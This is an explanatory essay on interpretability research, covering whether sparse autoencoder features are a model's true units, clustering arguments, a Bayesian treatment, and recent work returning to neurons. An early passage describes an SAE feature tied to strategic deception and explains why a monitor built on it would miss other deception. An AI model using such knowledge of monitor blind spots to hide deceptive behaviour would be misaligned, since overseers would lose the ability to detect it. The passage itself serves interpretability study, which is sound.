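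Clustering can't replace this test, because made-up features can cluster better than real ones. Take 20 biology features with mutual cosine similarities of 0.09. Average ten of them to make one fake feature, and average the other ten to make a second. The cosine similarity between the two fakes is

$$\frac{100\times0.09}{10+90\times0.09}\approx0.50$$

The averages are close because the shared component adds up while the differences partly cancel.

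The distinction between describing activations and finding the units a model uses matters in practice. In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE trained on a model's activations during strategy games finds a feature that is active during strategic deception. The model has no such unit, and the deception comes from a more general unit for power dynamics. A monitor based on the SAE feature would miss other kinds of deception that the general unit produces.

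### How strong the "strong" hypothesis is

Smith finds good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, but little for the strong version, that networks represent all or nearly all features as directions. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and monosemanticity both held, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and one could check the model for safety by going through the catalogue.

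Monosemanticity could fail even if the strong hypothesis were true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model had a feature like this, it would be hard to interpret from the texts that activated it. The meaning of a feature can also depend on where the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that distinguished singular from plural nouns within one grammatical circuit but looked more specific when judged by the texts that activated them most.

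Smith objects to the strong hypothesis itself, arguing that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program needs some representation of the board, but it may not need one for the rule that knights move in an L-shape. That knowledge could consist entirely of how the program's parts behave. In a later review of the essay, Smith writes that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, and stresses a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, how does the feature understand it? The regress doesn't show that the model has no features, but it does show that features can't be the whole explanation, because we still need to know what activates them and what they do next.

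Smith also argues that if a true set of features existed, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on it. Smith knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models. Gerasimov and colleagues have since found that SAEs partly converge, both in artificial data and in GPT-2, but not on a single complete set of features.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models fully into interpretable components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its stated reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change isn't direct evidence that true features don't exist.

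### The argument from failed clustering

The argument against SAE features has four premises:

1. True features correspond to meanings that people recognise, such as chemistry.
2. Related meanings occur together in text.
3. Features that occur together have related directions.
4. SAE features with related meanings don't have related directions.

If all four are true, SAE features aren't the true features. But each premise has problems.

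True features may not match academic subjects. Universities find it useful to separate biology from chemistry, but a model doesn't need a unit for either to predict the next word. It could instead have units for chemical formulas, laboratory instructions and cautious claims, all of which appear in both subjects. Two features labeled "chemistry" could then be barely related in the model, and closely related features could have labels from different subjects. Smith raises a similar problem with simple concepts. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds, or whether a model should have features for both "dog" and "greyhound".

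The premise about co-occurrence usually holds for related subjects, but not for alternative spellings such as "colour" and "color". Shared contexts can still bring the directions for the two spellings together, so exceptions to this premise weaken the argument less than exceptions to the others.

It is much less clear that co-occurring features should have related directions. Overlap helps when a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, but perpendicular directions are ideal when there is room for them, as Prieto and colleagues found with 12 correlated features in 12 dimensions. A true set of features could therefore fail to cluster because the model had enough dimensions.

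Being easy to read from the activations doesn't determine the angles between feature directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* only requires each linear probe to respond with a value near 1 to its own feature and near 0 to every other feature.

The earlier "enzyme" example shows how much freedom this leaves. Take the directions for biology and chemistry, shrink the first coordinate, which they share, from 0.8 to 0.1, and leave their separate coordinates at 0.6. The same probes still recover both strengths exactly, but the cosine similarity falls from 0.64 to

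$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.6^2}\approx0.03$$

A linear readout works equally well on both arrangements, but anyone who expected true features to cluster would accept only the first.

The results of Zhang and Wang and of Templeton and colleagues show that SAE features with related meanings can have related directions, so the premise that they don't is false as a general claim. It does hold for some groups, such as the spelling features, and seems to be untested for biology and chemistry.

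Even a real failure to cluster could mean that the SAE had succeeded. Suppose the model writes perpendicular vectors for scientific writing, for what is specific to biology, and for what is specific to chemistry. An SAE that learned these three vectors would have found the model's units, and its features would not cluster. If the SAE instead merged the scientific vector into each subject's feature, as in the earlier cases of absorption, the features would cluster because they share that vector, even though the SAE had missed the model's units.

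At most, the argument would show that these SAE features aren't the true ones. It wouldn't show whether true features exist, because a different method might still find them.

### The argument from successful clustering

The opposite argument concerns what it takes to explain an activation space. Suppose SAEs reconstructed activations exactly and every feature had a precise label. Under the simplest version of superposition, a complete explanation would consist of the labels, each feature's strength on every text, and the fact that the directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary.

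Someone who built a new activation space from that explanation could put the direction for Tuesday next to the one for tax law. The same features would be active on the same texts, but the weekdays would no longer form a circle in the right order. A later layer that relied on the circle would stop working. Giving the builder the decoder matrix would fix this but explain little, because the matrix is a table of millions of numbers that nobody understands.

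This is a good argument that a list of features is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the features are the wrong units. A list of the chemical elements in random order leaves out the pattern of the periodic table, but it contains the right elements. There could be a unique set of true features that the model uses, and we would still have to explain how they are arranged.

A thought experiment supports a more radical conclusion, that the features an SAE finds may not be units of the space at all. In the experiment, every sentence on the internet is a point in a space, and the distance between two points matches the difference in meaning between the sentences. A sentence about a blue boat is close to sentences about other boats and to sentences about other blue things, so the space contains overlapping clusters for boats and for blue things. These clusters come from arranging sentences by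 meaning, not from combining a boat unit and a blue unit. An SAE trained on the space could still find features for both, with sensible labels and related neighbours.

The cosine similarities between features determine their arrangement completely, apart from a rotation of the whole space. The usual reply, that correlations between features may account for the structure, is therefore trivial if "correlations" means the table of these similarities. The table isn't a shorter description either. An SAE with 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions has about 38 million numbers in its decoder matrix but about 134 million pairwise similarities.

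The reply is more informative if "correlations" means how often features occur together in text, since we can measure that without looking at the directions. It is more informative still when the correlations follow a simple rule. The twelve months form 66 pairs, but Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the gap between them, which can take only six values. We can predict the circle from this rule, including the order of the months. This account adds to superposition without replacing its units. However, it can't explain the maps and circles that Prieto and colleagues found in networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, where the geometry came from the task.

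Increasing the size of the SAE might help show whether features form a limited set of units or a continuous space. If the set were limited, a growing SAE should eventually find every unit, and further features would add little. In a continuous space, it could keep dividing regions into smaller ones, as SAEs did on the artificial circle of Michaud and colleagues. Continued splitting wouldn't prove that the space is continuous, though, because a large SAE can also learn combinations of real units, such as "blue square".

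### When the data favour different features

Even someone who builds the data can be wrong about which features an SAE should find. In one toy experiment, every input had exactly one feature from each of two sets, $x_1$ or $x_2$ and $y_1$ or $y_2$, just as an object might have one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small ReLU network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, where it put $x_1$ opposite $x_2$ and $y_1$ opposite $y_2$, with the two pairs at right angles.

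The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations to try to recover the four features. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the features instead, each a combination such as $x_2$ with $y_1$. When the two active features always had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found any of the intended features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

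In the equal-strength case, every activation lies on a diagonal, so one diagonal feature describes it better than the two intended features. One of the researchers later agreed that the true features of this data set weren't the ones the researchers had intended. The independent case is more surprising, because the activations fill a square. The variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis can't single out either set of axes.

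The sparsity penalty can. Suppose the network's four directions have length one and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both sets of features reconstruct the activations exactly. For an activation with coordinates $x$ and $y$, the strengths add up to

$$|x|+|y|\ \text{ with the intended features},\qquad \sqrt2\,\max(|x|,|y|)\ \text{ with the diagonals}$$

The average penalties, before multiplying by the constant $\lambda$, are:

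| Activations | Intended features | Diagonal features |
|---|---|---|
| Two features active, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features active, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Only one feature active | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The diagonals have a lower sparsity penalty than the intended features when two features are active, but a higher one when only one is. If feature strengths are independent, the intended features have the lower penalty overall once more than about 22% of inputs contain a lone feature. Which set is favored depends on the mix of inputs, even though the network's four directions stay the same.

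Statistical independence is another reasonable criterion, and it gives the opposite answer for the square. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ are independent, but those along the diagonals aren't, because a large value on one limits the possible values on the other. A method that looked for independent components would therefore choose the intended features, while an SAE chooses the diagonals. The activations have at least two good descriptions, so we need a further reason to call one of them true.

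The network's weights provide such a reason, because its matrix has one column for each intended feature. Heimersheim's test would therefore identify those four directions and reject the diagonals. So, for the same activations, testing which features exist can give different results from testing which features the network uses. This doesn't make the intended features more natural in general, since the researchers required the network to output exactly those four.

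Both sets consist of four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, so their tables of cosine similarities are identical. No measure of clustering based on relative geometry could tell them apart.

### What clustering can tell apart

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a cluster should change our beliefs. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'}P(E\mid H')\,P(H')}$$

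Consider four possible accounts of what an SAE has found:

- Independent true features: the SAE has recovered the model's units, which occur independently of one another.
- Correlated true features: the SAE has recovered the model's units, and some of them tend to occur together.
- Continuous semantic space: the model has no separate units, and the SAE has divided a space arranged by meaning.
- SAE artefact: the model has separate units, but the SAE has merged them into combinations that overlap.

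Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.25. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration. "Clusters" means that features with related meanings are closer together than expected under the label-shuffling test.

| Hypothesis | Probability of clusters | Updated probability if clusters appear | Updated probability if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent true features | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
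| Correlated true features | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Continuous semantic space | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| SAE artefact | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Finding clusters nearly rules out independent true features. But it doesn't help distinguish correlated true features from a continuous space, because both predict clusters equally strongly. It also barely changes the probability of an artefact.

In the last column, the total probability that the SAE has found true features, whether independent or correlated, rises from 0.50 to 0.62 if no clusters appear and falls to 0.40 if they do. This goes against the argument from failed clustering, but it depends on treating independent features as a serious possibility. They probably aren't one for language, since topics clearly occur together. Someone who gave independent features a starting probability near zero would learn much less from a failure to cluster.

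If the model had enough room for correlated features to be nearly perpendicular, their probability of clustering might be 0.3 instead of 0.8. Finding a cluster would then raise the odds of a continuous space over correlated features by a factor of about 2.7. Nobody knows how many features a language model has per dimension, so we can't say which probability is closer to the truth.

Two further observations would do more to separate the hypotheses. The first is whether clusters persist across SAEs of different sizes and types, which an artefact makes unlikely. The second is whether SAEs with different starting weights find the same individual directions, which a continuous space makes unlikely. With these invented likelihoods:

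| Hypothesis | Clusters persist | Same directions reappear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent true features | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correlated true features | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Continuous semantic space | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SAE artefact | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If clusters appeared and persisted, and the same directions reappeared, correlated true features would have a probability of 0.74 and a continuous space 0.19. If the clusters persisted but the directions changed, the figures would be 0.18 and 0.73. (The calculation assumes that the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.)

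Evidence from real SAEs is mixed, since many features reappear when an SAE is retrained from new starting weights and many don't. This is probably because different hypotheses hold for different concepts. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found looks like a separate unit, while temperature looks like a continuous range that an SAE has to divide up. Applying the table to one group of features at a time would therefore work better.

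### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the model's own neurons are better candidates for its units than SAE features are. In a transformer, neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A typical neuron in a current model computes a number from the input $\mathbf{x}$ and multiplies it by a fixed output vector:

$$a_k(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad \text{output}=\sum_k a_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

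SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron adds its output vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles.

Neurons have an advantage over SAE features because the model's weights determine their directions. The residual stream can be rotated freely, but mixing neurons by rotation would change what the block computes, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. In general, one can only reorder or rescale neurons without changing the computation. As Shone and Dunlap note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), each neuron's output vector is a column of a weight matrix. It therefore meets Heimersheim's request in a literal sense, and it doesn't depend on an SAE's size or starting weights. But a randomly initialised network also has neurons, so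 we need further evidence that neurons have understandable roles.

Researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they misread much of the evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The newer estimate depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job, so the difference between the two figures isn't a direct measure of improvement.

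Cammarata explains mixed responses by noting that a neuron can spread from one pattern to a neighbouring one as it develops. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The grouping looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the first and last patterns. A table of human subjects would not group these patterns together, because their connection comes from the neuron's history.

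Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Smith's point that meaning depends on use. The "John" neuron also weakens the premise that a model's units should correspond to human subjects, since it is organised around a name that occurs in both computing and religion.

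However, a neuron with a clear role needn't correspond to a whole concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact's representation was interpretable but spread across many neurons. In the follow-up work, selected neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

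Neurons also have to provide a sparse description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role far more important than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

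*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 23 open ones, with the same limit of 2.9% extra loss, and found less sparsity. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. An explanation that lists so many active neurons may be faithful, but it would be long.

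Some of the neatness may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but almost as selective when k-means sorted the tokens instead. It is unclear whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

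Neurons don't provide one fixed list of concepts either. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Elhage and colleagues had suggested defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron to. If these properties keep getting narrower as networks grow, that definition may never yield a final list. Each model could have a definite set of units, but models would not converge on a single set as they grow.

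Neurons and SAE features can be compatible, because they can describe different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream has more need for compression. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has a single clear role.

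This suggests that SAE features may also cluster because some of the same neurons contribute to them. Suppose two features are each the sum of ten neurons' output vectors, and all the vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. If the features share three of those neurons, their cosine similarity is 0.3. Biology and chemistry features, for example, could be close because neurons for molecules or laboratory equipment contribute to both.

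A researcher could test this without an SAE by running the label-shuffling test on neurons' output vectors, labeling each neuron by the texts that activate it. If output vectors for biology were closer to those for chemistry than to those for law, the SAE couldn't be responsible. If they weren't, but SAE features from the same layers still showed this pattern, shared neurons would be a plausible explanation, and counting them would show how much of the pattern they explain.
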